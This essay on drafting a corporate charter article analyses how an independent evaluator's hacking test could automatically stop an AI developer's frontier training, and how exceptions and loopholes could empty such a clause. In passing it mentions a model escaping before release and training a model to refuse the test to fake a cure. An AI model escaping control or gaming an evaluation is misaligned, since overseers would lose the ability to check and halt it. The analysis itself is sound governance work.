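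The opposite danger is that the client wants the opinion too much. In 2005 Loews, a holding company, put its gas pipelines into a partnership called Boardwalk and sold interests in it to the public. Loews kept a right to buy those investors out if federal pipeline regulation became unfavorable to such partnerships. Before Loews could use that right, the partnership needed an opinion from lawyers that its tax status was reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the maximum rates it could charge.

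Traynor (2025), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, recounts what happened after the regulator proposed an unfavorable change in March 2018. Boardwalk preliminarily assessed the effect on its rates as roughly neutral. Loews asked for the opinion from Mike Rosenwasser of Baker Botts, who had drafted the buyout right in 2005. Loews also edited a Boardwalk press release, replacing a statement that the change would barely affect rates with one about revenues. A Baker Botts specialist in pipeline regulation said the change was not final and probably would not affect Boardwalk's rates, but Rosenwasser told Loews's general counsel, "we're already there".

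The opinion's reasoning was that maximum rates depend on costs, costs include a tax allowance, and the regulator was removing the allowance, so maximum rates would fall. It didn't address whether anyone would actually reset Boardwalk's rates. Another law firm gave a qualified opinion that the first was acceptable, and Loews completed the buyout. The next day the regulator issued further decisions, and its March actions turned out to have no effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates.

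In 2021 the Court of Chancery found that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith, and awarded the investors almost $700 million, according to the Florida Bar Business Law Section's *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026). The Supreme Court reversed in 2022 because the partnership agreement protected a general partner that relied on lawyers' advice. It did not review the finding of bad faith, and in December 2025 a majority held that this finding still stood. Morris James' *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026) explains that the majority treated the lawyers' good faith as a separate condition of the buyout and sent back a claim that Loews had wrongfully interfered with the partnership agreement.

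The latest ruling, the Delaware Supreme Court's short January 20 order in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026), revived a claim that Loews had unjustly enriched itself through the buyout. Investors were still litigating in 2026 over a buyout that closed in 2018.

A report that permits training to restart carries the same risk, because the company would be commissioning it and would need a favorable finding. The dissenting justices in the Boardwalk case thought it was enough that the lawyers honestly believed their opinion. On that view, a badly reasoned safety report would stand if its author sincerely believed it. The drafter should give the evaluator a fixed list of safeguards to check and not add a term that protects the company merely because it obtained a report.

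### Appointing and paying the evaluator

If management picks the evaluator each time, it can pick a lenient one, much as General Growth replaced its subsidiaries' independent directors before it needed their votes. The choice should belong to someone else, for a term that the company can't cut short:

"The holder of the Class S share appoints the Evaluator and a Reserve Evaluator, each for one term of four years. Only that holder may remove either of them, and only for fraud, incapacity or an undisclosed conflict of interest. Removal does not affect a report already delivered."

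A nonprofit or a trust could hold the Class S share. OpenAI already has a nonprofit and Anthropic has a trust, though OpenAI's nonprofit is less independent because its board overlaps with the company's. Limiting evaluators to a single term loses experience, but an evaluator who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please anyone.

The conflict rule needs to define conflicts and require their disclosure. In a 2026 appeal over an earnout, *Fortis v. Stillfront*, the sellers' representative complained that the decision-maker had an undisclosed conflict. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the award anyway, according to McCarter & English's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB*. That dispute was arbitrated, so it is not a close guide to an expert's conflicts, but a drafter should not leave the matter to general law. The charter could bar the evaluator and its senior staff from owning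 the company's stock, working for a rival developer, or doing other paid work for the company during the term and for two years afterwards.

The evaluator's fee should be the same whatever the result. The company could put all four years' fees in escrow at the start, so that it cannot withhold an installment after a bad report. At $5 million a year, the total would be $20 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing.

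Appointing an evaluator does not by itself oblige it to do anything. Informa noted in the Penton dispute that Ernst & Young was bound by its engagement letter, not by the merger agreement. The two sides then deadlocked over the letter's terms, and the accountants could not start. A charter should attach the essential terms of the engagement contract and forbid covered training until the company has signed that contract.

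### Access, deadlines and the report

The Georgia Security case shows how a few missing records can affect whether a payment is owed. The seller had a right to records "reasonably necessary to verify" the payment. It asked for eleven categories, and the buyer produced about 500 documents but refused to hand over some emails. The seller says it found at least $215,000 of uncounted revenue in documents on just eleven customer accounts. That would bring the buyer's original figure to about $2.65 million, which is above the threshold. Laster let the claim about withheld information proceed, but the seller had to go to court more than a year after first asking for the documents.

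A training run would be over by then. The evaluator should therefore decide what it needs, and a refusal should have an immediate consequence:

"Within five days after a covered model's training passes a compute mark, the corporation shall give the Evaluator access to the latest saved weights with safeguards disabled, and to any record or employee that the Evaluator considers useful for the test or for checking the safeguards. The corporation may require the work to take place on its own premises and computers. The Evaluator may make its own inquiries.

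"A stop begins if the Evaluator notifies the corporation in writing that it lacks this access and the Evaluator still lacks it three days later. The stop ends when the Evaluator confirms in writing that it has access."

Testing on the company's premises reduces the risk that someone steals the weights from the evaluator. The sentence on inquiries matters because the Penton contract limited the accountants to written submissions and forbade an independent review. Under the same limits, an evaluator would have only the company's account of its own model and could do little.

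Under a strict deadline, a slow or hostile evaluator could stop training by doing nothing. The charter can let the evaluator, but not the company, extend the deadline once by 15 days. If a model passes a compute mark on March 1, the company has to give access by March 6 and the report is due on March 31, or April 15 with the extension. If no report has arrived by then, training stops and the Reserve Evaluator takes over, with a report due by May 15. The company could still lose a month through no fault of its own, but it can reduce that risk by letting the Reserve Evaluator observe the first test.

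The report should be short and give the digital fingerprints of the test and the model, the settings, the number of attempts and successes, the dates, and any access the company refused. The evaluator should put its reasoning in an annex, so that the company cannot call the report defective because of a weak paragraph. The stop begins when the company "receives" the report, so the charter should state that delivery to the company's registered agent, the representative every Delaware corporation must keep in the state to accept legal papers, counts as receipt.

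The company must not be able to choose which test result to submit. A model that really succeeds 60% of the time will succeed fewer than 20 times in 40 attempts about 7% of the time. If the company could commission ten private tests and submit the lowest score, it would have a better than even chance of avoiding the stop. The article should provide that only the Evaluator's report counts, that the Evaluator runs the test once for each compute mark, and that the company may not see or approve a draft.

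### Evaluators' position in 2026

Developers still largely set the terms on which outside evaluators work. They decide whom to admit, though the access they give can be good, as AISI's was when it tested the Astra models. They can also set conditions on what an evaluator may publish. METR, for example, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text.

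The White House has pushed companies toward outside review. On December 3, 2026, it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before those standards exist. The accord is voluntary. An auditor who checks internal controls does not have to run a test like Harbor, and one the company pays for that work would be ineligible as Evaluator under the conflict rule above.

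Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

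The public accounts do not settle who is right. A charter can make such a dispute less likely by creating an approved channel:

"Any employee may answer the Evaluator's questions, and may send it records relevant to its work, through a secure channel that the Evaluator controls. The corporation shall not punish an employee for doing so honestly."

A channel like this would have given the researchers a permitted way to share sensitive information if OpenAI's account is correct, and would have prevented the company from dismissing them for using it if the researchers' account is correct. The protection should cover only that channel, because a company must still be able to discipline someone who sends model weights or security details anywhere else.

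## Exceptions and overrides that can empty the clause

Even a report that the company cannot dispute will not stop training if the charter contains an exception the company can apply itself. The common exceptions all meet real needs, and investors' lawyers will ask for most of them, but nearly all of them, as usually worded, return the decision to the board.

### Words that rank one sentence above another

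An exception doesn't have to be in the pause article. Suppose another part of the charter lets the board "approve any research program", and the pause article begins:

"Subject to the other provisions of this certificate, the corporation shall not conduct covered training during a stop."

A clause that is "subject to" another provision yields to it, so if the pause clause is subject to a research exception, the board could approve a training run as research. "Notwithstanding" makes a clause override the provision it names. As Laster notes, the legislature used that word in section 122(18) to validate governance agreements despite section 141(a).

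The pause article should open with "Notwithstanding any other provision of this certificate". If a later amendment adds an article with the same opening, the two will conflict and a judge will have to choose between them. A drafter can reduce that risk by adding "including any provision adopted later that does not expressly name this Article". Neither phrase lets a charter override the Delaware General Corporation Law.

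### The fiduciary out

A loose fiduciary out reads:

"This Article does not apply if the board determines in good faith that compliance would be inconsistent with its fiduciary duties."

Investors want a board override because nobody can foresee every situation, and a pause might one day ruin the company for no benefit. But a stockholder who challenged the board's determination would have to prove bad faith, so the override would leave the clause little stronger than one saying the company "may pause".

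The settlement over the Goosehead founders' approval rights used a tighter version. The board may act without the founders' approval if it "should reasonably determine" that doing so is "necessary to comply with its fiduciary duties". It must first give the founders reasonable notice and a chance to speak at a board meeting.

Laster called this standard "tight". It gives directors less protection than the business judgment rule because the founders could sue over whether the board's determination was reasonable, whether the action was necessary, and whether they received proper notice. He compared the standard to enhanced scrutiny, the closer review that Delaware courts give to decisions such as selling control of a company.

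Suppose a halt would cost an AI developer $5 billion and let a rival take the lead. Under the business judgment rule, a board that preferred to keep training would almost certainly win. Under the Goosehead test, it would need reasonable grounds for concluding that its duties required training, which is much harder to show because those duties usually leave directors a choice. In a public benefit corporation, section 365(b) would protect an informed and disinterested decision to continue the halt, so the board's duties would rarely require training. The board would have its strongest argument if the halt were about to bankrupt the company.

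The Goosehead wording fits a charter awkwardly. A valid charter limit changes the directors' duties, so those duties could never require them to break it, and the exception would never apply. To give the exception some effect, a judge would probably ask what the directors' duties would be without the pause article. That would reopen the argument about costs and rivals that the article was meant to settle.

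The wording is also untested, since Laster described it to approve a settlement. Goosehead's founders had a personal stake and a contract to enforce, while a pause trigger may have no one in that position to defend it. The board could even skip the notice and hearing if it reasonably determined that its duties required this. Laster wrote that the founders could no longer use "hard contractual power" to get their way. If a tight fiduciary out removes that power from a veto, it would also remove it from a pause trigger.

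The safest course is to leave the fiduciary out of the charter. If investors insist on one, the board should have to go to court before training resumes:

"If the board reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties, apart from this Article, require covered training during a stop, it may give the Evaluator and the holder of the Class S share 14 days' written notice and then ask the court to confirm that determination. The holder may oppose the request. The stop continues unless the court confirms the determination."

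### Waiver by the board

"The board may waive this Article by unanimous vote."

A waiver protects the company from an absurd result, such as a stop caused by a faulty test. Unanimity sounds strict, but directors who all want to win the same race may well agree, and whoever elects them can replace one who doesn't. A court would also review the waiver as an ordinary business decision. A narrower version deals with the faulty test and nothing else:

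"A stop ends if the Evaluator certifies in writing that the report that began it was wrong and that a correct report would not have begun a stop."

### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

"This Article does not apply while another developer is training a comparable model without comparable safeguards."

There is a serious case for a competitor clause, because a company that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful developer. Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem", since one developer's protections do much less good if others do not adopt them. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders argued that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wrote that the company's September pause came "at a real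 competitive cost".

The leading developers' safety frameworks already take rivals into account.

| Framework | What the rival has done | What the developer may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | It must stay "more protective than the other AI developer" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026, on misuse | Made a similarly capable model public with few safeguards | Count the added risk of its own release as low | Other factors also count |
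| Google DeepMind, April 2026, on security | Secured a model with similar capabilities or risks less strictly than Google's recommended level | Accept security that matches the rival's | Google must judge the security adequate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Come close to having a similar model, without showing that its risks are contained | Continue without breaking its promise to delay | Anthropic assesses the evidence |

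Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more permissive than OpenAI's on this point, because matching a careless rival's security can be enough to proceed, even with further development, while OpenAI must do better than the rival. Both companies judge the evidence themselves. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that Google's framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

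Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause is also unclear about which rivals it covers. The framework refers to a rival that might "develop or release" a dangerous model, while OpenAI's announcement mentions only a rival that "releases" one. The difference would matter in a charter because an outsider can test a released model but may know almost nothing about one still in training.

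Google's reasoning works better for releases than for training. If criminals can already use a similar unprotected model, releasing another may add little risk. But training can produce a model more capable than any that exists, or one that escapes before release, and a rival's carelessness does not reduce either danger.

A competitor clause also becomes weaker as more companies adopt it. If two developers both have one, each can cite the other's training as its reason to continue. With six developers, one careless company is enough to release the other five. Such a company will usually exist, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-makers.

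A limit that bound every developer would meet the concern better. OpenAI's November proposal is a start, but Constantin points out that it does not set the first limit or specify who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Until such a limit exists, a drafter who accepts the case for an exception can let the company catch up with a released model, but not pass it:

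"If the Evaluator reports that another developer's publicly available model, with its safeguards on, completed the Harbor test in at least 20 of 40 attempts, the corporation may conduct covered training for 60 days. This permission ends early if any covered model completes the test in at least as many attempts as the other developer's model did. The permission applies only once in each stop."

If the company's model has succeeded 23 times and the rival's 31 times, the company may train for 60 days or until one of its models reaches 31. If the company's model has already succeeded 33 times, the company may not train at all. The comparison favors caution because the evaluator tests the company's model with safeguards off. The evaluator would need permission to test more often than the article otherwise allows, perhaps every week.

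Under the OpenAI Charter's competitor clause, by contrast, OpenAI is supposed to stop competing with a careful rival that gets close to AGI and start helping it. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by that promise and to describe how it is preparing to keep it.

### Safety research

"This Article does not apply to safety research."

The definition of covered training forbids even a short fine-tuning run that would remove a dangerous behavior from a released model, so some exception is sensible. Developers may also need to study how to control the model that caused the stop. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, its plan for strengthening safeguards included alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended.

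The trouble is that the same training can make a model both safer and more capable. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better hacker if someone instructs it to hack. A company could describe months of reinforcement learning as alignment research, and an expert could honestly support that description. A limit on the amount of work is easier to apply than a test of the company's purpose:

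"During a stop, the corporation may change the weights of a model it has already released to remove a behavior that the Evaluator has identified in writing as dangerous. All such changes during one stop may use no more than 10²³ operations in total. The corporation may use the changed weights only to replace the released version."

The limit is a thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run. The last sentence keeps the company from using the repaired model as the starting point for its next one. Under this version, researchers can test and study an unreleased model but cannot run experiments that change its weights.

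### Government orders and emergencies

"The board may suspend this Article in an emergency or when national security requires."

A company has to obey a valid federal order whatever its charter provides, and it may need to act quickly during a cyberattack. But a board could use an exception for "national security" to justify almost any frontier training run. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". If that stake is enough to invoke the exception, the exception covers the same models that the clause is supposed to stop.

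The narrower version requires an order:

"The corporation may conduct covered training during a stop to the extent that a written, legally binding order of the United States government requires it. A request, permit or contract is not an order. The permission ends when the order ends."

The second sentence matters because AI developers sell to governments (OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, for example), so a company that wanted to resume training could ask a friendly agency for a new project. If the order is secret, a judge can examine it in private.

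An emergency exception is harder to justify. A company under attack can use its existing models to find and repair weaknesses without changing any weights. Even if training would help, it would probably take too long to be an emergency measure.

### Cure periods, qualifiers and expiry dates

Loan agreements often give a borrower time to fix a breach before the lender can act, and a lawyer may copy that into the charter:

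"A stop begins if the corporation has not cured the triggering fact within 60 days."

A cure period makes sense for a missing signature but not for a test result, because the danger lies in what the model can do. Some training runs take only weeks, so the company could finish one during the cure period. It could also claim a cure by training the model to refuse the test's tasks, but anyone with the weights could reverse that training. The charter should limit cure periods to paperwork and access, such as the three days the earlier clause gives the company to restore the evaluator's access.

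Qualifiers such as "material" and "reasonable efforts" can weaken the main rule without looking like exceptions:

"The corporation shall use reasonable efforts to stop any material covered training."

Qualifiers such as "reasonable efforts" and "material" protect a company that has honestly tried to comply but missed one small job on a forgotten machine. However, "reasonable efforts" replaces a duty to stop with a duty to try. The Williams merger case shows that such a duty requires positive steps, but a company could take those steps and still fail to stop. "Material" lets a company that spends billions argue that a $50 million run is minor.

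The Goosehead settlement shows how much qualifiers can narrow a restriction. Under the settlement, the founders' right of approval covers a new line of business only if it is "material" and is neither similar or related to the existing business nor a "reasonable extension" of it. An AI developer could describe almost any new model as an extension of its last one. Google DeepMind similarly requires a repeat assessment for a new version of a model only if the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

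A number protects the honest company without these arguments:

"The corporation does not breach this Article if covered training of no more than 10²¹ operations in total continues by mistake during a stop, and the corporation halts it within 24 hours after discovering it."

An expiry date looks like the most reasonable request of all:

"This Article expires on January 1, 2030."

Tests go out of date, and founders in 2027 cannot know what will be dangerous in 2030. But a board that dislikes the article only has to wait, and a stop that begins in December 2029 would last a few weeks. Tying the expiry to an event can be worse if the company controls the event. A clause that expired "when the corporation adopts an equivalent policy" would put the company back where Anthropic was before it dropped its pause commitment. A review date is safer:

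"The board shall put this Article to a stockholder vote at the 2030 annual meeting. The Article remains in effect unless the stockholders approve an amendment. An amendment does not end a stop that has already begun unless it expressly provides that it does."

### Who has to prove that an exception applies

Suppose the company claims that it fine-tuned a released model only to remove a dangerous behavior, and the evidence at trial is evenly balanced. Whichever party has the burden of proof, the company or the stockholder, will lose.

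Courts often place the burden on the party that relies on an exception, but a drafter should not count on it. In the Juniper Financial case, Noble resolved doubt about a waiver against the investor relying on a special voting right. A developer could argue that a stockholder enforcing a pause trigger is in the same position. The fairer rule for a training stop puts the burden on the company, which has the training records, employs the engineers and chose to rely on the exception.

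The burden of proof is not enough, because a company that loses a trial after the run has finished still has the model. The charter should therefore also settle what happens before the trial:

"The exceptions in this Article are the only ones, and a court shall read them narrowly. The corporation has the burden of proving that an exception applies. It may not rely on an exception until five days after giving the Evaluator and the holder of the Class S share written notice of the facts."

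Five days would give the share's holder time to ask for an emergency order. A judge would probably respect the allocation of the burden but would still decide independently whether to grant the order.

### How a restart condition can become an override

"A stop ends when the board is satisfied that adequate safeguards are in place."

This sentence contains no exception, but the pause could end the next morning if the board is satisfied. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, because its halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. A company in that position can write the standard after the danger appears, when it knows which safeguards it already has.

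If the charter requires "a safety case" for a restart but does not specify what the document must prove, the company can restart with a weak one. Even OpenAI, which favors requiring safety documentation during training, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The restart clause drafted earlier avoids these problems by requiring the evaluator to report that every safeguard listed in the article is in place, but it still has a gap. Suppose a model succeeds in 23 of 40 attempts, the company installs the safeguards, and training resumes. At the next compute mark, the model succeeds in 36 of 40. This triggers another stop, but the evaluator could end it the same day because the safeguards are already in place. The company could then keep training any model, however capable, under safeguards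 chosen for one that succeeds about half the time.

A second level closes much of the gap:

"If the report that began the stop shows 35 or more successes, the stop ends only when the Evaluator also reports that every safeguard in List B is in place. A report that ends a stop must be based on an inspection made after the stop began."

List B could require, for example, stronger protection of the weights and a successful drill in shutting down the training run. It would eventually become inadequate too, because models could keep improving after scoring 40 out of 40. A cautious founder could have the charter require a stop after a perfect score, until the stockholders approve a harder test and a new list of safeguards.

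## A complete clause tested on three sets of facts

The wordings chosen so far fit into a single charter article. Its subject is new, but filed Delaware charters already contain numerical triggers, automatic results and restrictions that need an outsider's approval to lift.

The *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2021) of Bilander Acquisition Corp., a blank-check company, converts 40% of the Class B shares into Class A shares automatically when a "First Price Trigger" occurs. The trigger occurs if the Class A shares close at $12 or more on any 20 trading days within a 30-trading-day period after the company's merger. Because the charter fixes the price, the number of days and the period, anyone with the exchange's closing prices can check whether the trigger has occurred. A trigger of 20 successes in 40 attempts can be checked the same way, except that someone has to run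 the test.

TXSE Group's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the charter of a company formed to run a Texas stock exchange, is a useful model for a restart. Nobody may own more than 40% of the stock while the company controls an exchange. A buyer can exceed the limit only if they give written notice, normally 45 days ahead, the board passes a resolution, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves it. The company can also demand "complete information" from stockholders it suspects of breaking the limits. The clause below gives the Evaluator a similar right to demand information from the company.

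Another of TXSE's terms would ruin a pause trigger because it makes the board's good-faith findings "conclusive and binding". That is reasonable when a board is policing stockholders, but under a pause trigger the board would be judging its own company.

Anthropic's older certificates had two features to avoid. One trigger, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, depended on the board's own determination that the company had raised $6 billion. That did little harm because money raised is easy to check, but a model's abilities are harder to check. Earlier versions also required special approval for matters listed in a secret agreement. According to loops, the latest version no longer includes this term. The clause below puts its details in annexes that the company would file with the charter.

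This clause is an illustration, not legal advice. Annex 1 would specify the Harbor test's version, settings and successor. Annex 2 would list the safeguards needed for each range of scores and require an inspection after the stop begins. Annex 3 would cover the Evaluator's term, pay, conflicts of interest and replacement.

| Part | Text | Choice made, and what it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | "Covered training" means creating or changing a covered model's weights by any method. A "covered model" (a) takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, counting every contributing run and any planned work; or (b) learns from the outputs of a model in (a), using more than 10²³ operations. The corporation conducts any training that it, or an entity whose training it can block, performs, directs, pays for or knowingly supplies with weights, on anyone's computers. Annexes 1 (test), 2 (safeguards)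 and 3 (Evaluator) are part of this certificate. | Covers every change to the weights; gives up harmless fine-tuning during a stop. |
| 2. Triggering fact | A stop begins when the corporation receives the Evaluator's signed report that a covered model completed the Harbor test in at least 20 of 40 attempts. A stop also begins if, for any reason, no report from the Evaluator arrives within 30 days after a covered model's training passes 10²⁵ operations or any later doubling. | Uses a count and a deadline; gives up dangers that a hacking test cannot detect. |
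| 3. Evaluator | The holder of the Class S share appoints the Evaluator, an expert and not an arbitrator. The corporation shall give any access that the Evaluator considers useful. The Evaluator may extend the 30-day deadline in writing, once, by 15 days. Its report is final and binding on the test settings and the number of successes, except in cases of fraud, bad faith or manifest error. The court decides every other question. | Has an outsider count and a court interpret; gives up the faster stop for refused access drafted earlier. |
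| 4. Consequence | Notwithstanding any other Article, the corporation lacks the power and authority to conduct covered training during a stop. A stop needs no act of the board or an officer. The chief executive shall halt covered training within 24 hours after learning of a stop. | Removes a power; gives up the board's judgment in a case nobody foresaw. |
| 5. Exceptions | The only exceptions are (a) training that a written, binding order of the United States government requires; and (b) changes to a released model, of at most 10²³ operations per stop, to remove a behavior the Evaluator has identified in writing as dangerous. The corporation must prove any exception. | Closes the list; gives up the chance to catch up with a rival. |
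| 6. Restart | A stop that began for lack of a report ends when the report arrives. Any other stop ends when the corporation receives the Evaluator's signed report that every safeguard Annex 2 requires for the reported score is in place. The end of a stop does not authorize training conducted during it. | Relies on an outsider's inspection; gives up a quick restart if the Evaluator is slow. |
| 7. Duties and contracts | This Article limits the board's authority under sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a). Directors shall balance the section 365(a) interests in every decision left to them, but may not conduct covered training during a stop because the balance favors it. This Article prevails over any contract with a current or prospective stockholder, including one under section 122(18). | Takes the choice from the board openly; gives up the safer but weaker wording in the stated benefit. |

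Part 4 refers to "any other Article" rather than "any other provision" because the broader phrase would override the exceptions in Part 5.

### The company's scientists disagree with the report

On June 1 the company receives the Evaluator's signed report that a model whose training has just passed 4 × 10²⁵ operations completed the Harbor test in 22 of 40 attempts. The company's scientists run the test themselves and get 17. They also object that in three of the Evaluator's 22 successes, the model got in with a password that the test's designers had left in a file by mistake. Without those three, the score would be 19.

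The directors read both papers and vote to keep training. Their minutes record that the balance of interests favors continuing, and that an investor with a contractual right to approve any suspension longer than a week has refused consent. A stockholder sues.

The judge would check the computing records, which show that the model is covered, and then read the report and the proof of delivery. The report gives a score above 19, so on its face a stop began on June 1. After that the company had no power to train, so the business judgment rule does not protect the vote. Part 7 rules out both of the directors' reasons, since they may not rely on the balance of interests and the investor's contract yields to the Article.

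In the scientists' case, the words "final and binding on the test settings and the number of successes" make the Evaluator's count the one that matters. Even without those words, the score of 17 would be poor evidence of a mistake, because if a model succeeds half the time, two properly conducted runs of 40 attempts will differ by five or more successes about three times in ten.

The password gives the company a better argument. It doesn't show a manifest error, because the Evaluator's logs confirm that the model got in. But the company can argue that the dispute is about the meaning of "completed", which Part 3 leaves to the court. Annex 1 should define success as something a log can show, such as copying a named file. Otherwise, a judge who reads the restriction strictly could exclude the three attempts and find that the report never triggered a stop.

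The court needs the computing records, the report, the proof of delivery and the Evaluator's logs. Neither side has to prove that the model is or isn't dangerous.

If Part 3 did not include "and the number of successes", the report would bind the company only on the settings, and the court would have to decide the count along with the other questions. Each side would hire an expert, and the judge would have to go through the attempts one by one. Even if Annex 1 defined success clearly, the company could dispute whether particular attempts met the definition, and it would win if it successfully challenged three of the 22.

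### The company delays access and no report arrives

A model's training passes 2 × 10²⁵ operations on March 1, and the Evaluator asks for the weights the next day. The company's security staff insist on inspecting the Evaluator's equipment first. Then a power failure closes the data center for a week. The Evaluator gets access on March 24 and emails the company two days later that it needs until April 22. Its report arrives on April 20 and shows only 14 successes. The company has kept training throughout.

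No report had arrived by the March 31 deadline. Because Part 2 applies "for any reason", the judge does not have to decide whether the security inspection was genuine or how much of the delay the power failure caused. The low score ended the stop on April 20, but under Part 6 it did not authorize the training the company had done before then.

The parties could dispute whether the email granted an extension. The stockholder would say that asking for time is different from granting it, and that Part 3 does not allow 22 extra days. The company would say that the Evaluator is the one who grants extensions, that its email was in writing, and that the 22 days include the permitted 15. The company loses whether the stop began on March 31 and lasted 20 days, as the stockholder would argue, or began on April 15 and lasted five, as the company would.

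It might still win by disputing the first date. Suppose its engineers showed that the chips were less busy than the cloud company's records suggest, so that training did not pass the mark until March 7. With the extension, the deadline would have been April 21, and the report would have arrived a day early. The court therefore needs detailed computing logs as well as the email and the delivery record. A charter could avoid this dispute by making the cloud company's records decisive.

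The access wording drafted earlier would have stopped training by about March 10 if the Evaluator had complained promptly. Leaving it out shortened the clause but gave the company three more weeks of training.

A deadline can also rush the Evaluator, much as it rushes blank-check companies into mergers. An Evaluator that gets the weights a week before its report is due might sign a hurried report, and the extension lets it take more time instead.

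But the extension has to be limited. Without the words "once, by 15 days" in Part 3, the Evaluator could extend the deadline in writing for as long as it likes. If the judge treats the email as an extension, the new deadline is April 22, the report is on time and no stop begins. The words "for any reason" don't help the stockholder, because they apply only after a deadline has passed. The company would then benefit from its own delay in giving access, which is why the Evaluator needed more time.

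### A subsidiary distills the model on a partner's computers

On September 1 a report shows 27 successes, and the company halts its main run the same day. A week later a rival launches a stronger model. The company has a subsidiary, a joint venture in which it owns 40% of the voting stock and can veto the annual research budget. The joint venture plans to train a smaller model on text generated by the model from the halted run, using 6 × 10²³ operations on an outside partner's computers. The company's directors know about the plan but decide not to object, and their minutes cite the rival's launch.

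The size of the new model is no defense, because the run uses six times the limit in Part 1(b). The ownership of the computers is no defense either, because Part 1 covers training "on anyone's computers". The rival's launch, however worrying, is irrelevant because Part 5 lists "the only exceptions" and a rival's launch is not among them.

The case therefore depends on the words "an entity whose training it can block". The company would argue that it can refuse next year's budget but cannot stop a run that this year's budget already covers. The stockholder would answer that the directors discussed whether to object, which suggests they thought an objection would work. The joint venture agreement is the most important evidence, and the court might reasonably decide either way.

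Bilander Acquisition Corp.'s charter uses a broader test of control in its limits on deals with large stockholders. It defines control as the power to direct management through voting stock, "by contract, or otherwise", and presumes control at 20% of the voting stock unless the evidence shows the opposite. Under that presumption, the company would have to prove that its 40% stake gave it no control. The drawback is that an AI developer may own 20% of a start-up whose training it cannot stop, and would then have to prove that in court.

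The company could also argue that the phrase "learns from the outputs" is too broad. Much new text on the web comes from AI models, so almost any model trained on web pages learns a little from a frontier model. That argument fails here because the joint venture used text that it knew the stopped model had written. It would be a good argument if the joint venture had only collected public web pages, and a drafter could address it by limiting Part 1(b) to outputs obtained for training.

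Besides the agreement, the court needs the partner's invoices, which show the size of the run, and records of where the training text came from. Much of this evidence belongs to companies that the charter does not bind, so it may take longer to obtain than in the other two cases.

A drafter worried about schemes like this might copy another term from Bilander's charter. If someone structures a transaction to get around one of the charter's definitions, that definition is to be applied "otherwise than in strict conformity" with its wording. This term could help as a backup, but a judge who requires restrictions to be clearly expressed may be reluctant to enforce one that the charter does not spell out.

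Finally, if the clause did not include "or an entity whose training it can block", the stockholder would have to prove that the company itself performed, directed or paid for the run, or supplied weights for it. The joint venture used its own staff and budget, and it needed the stopped model's text but not its weights. Failing to object to a run is not the same as directing it, so the company would probably win.
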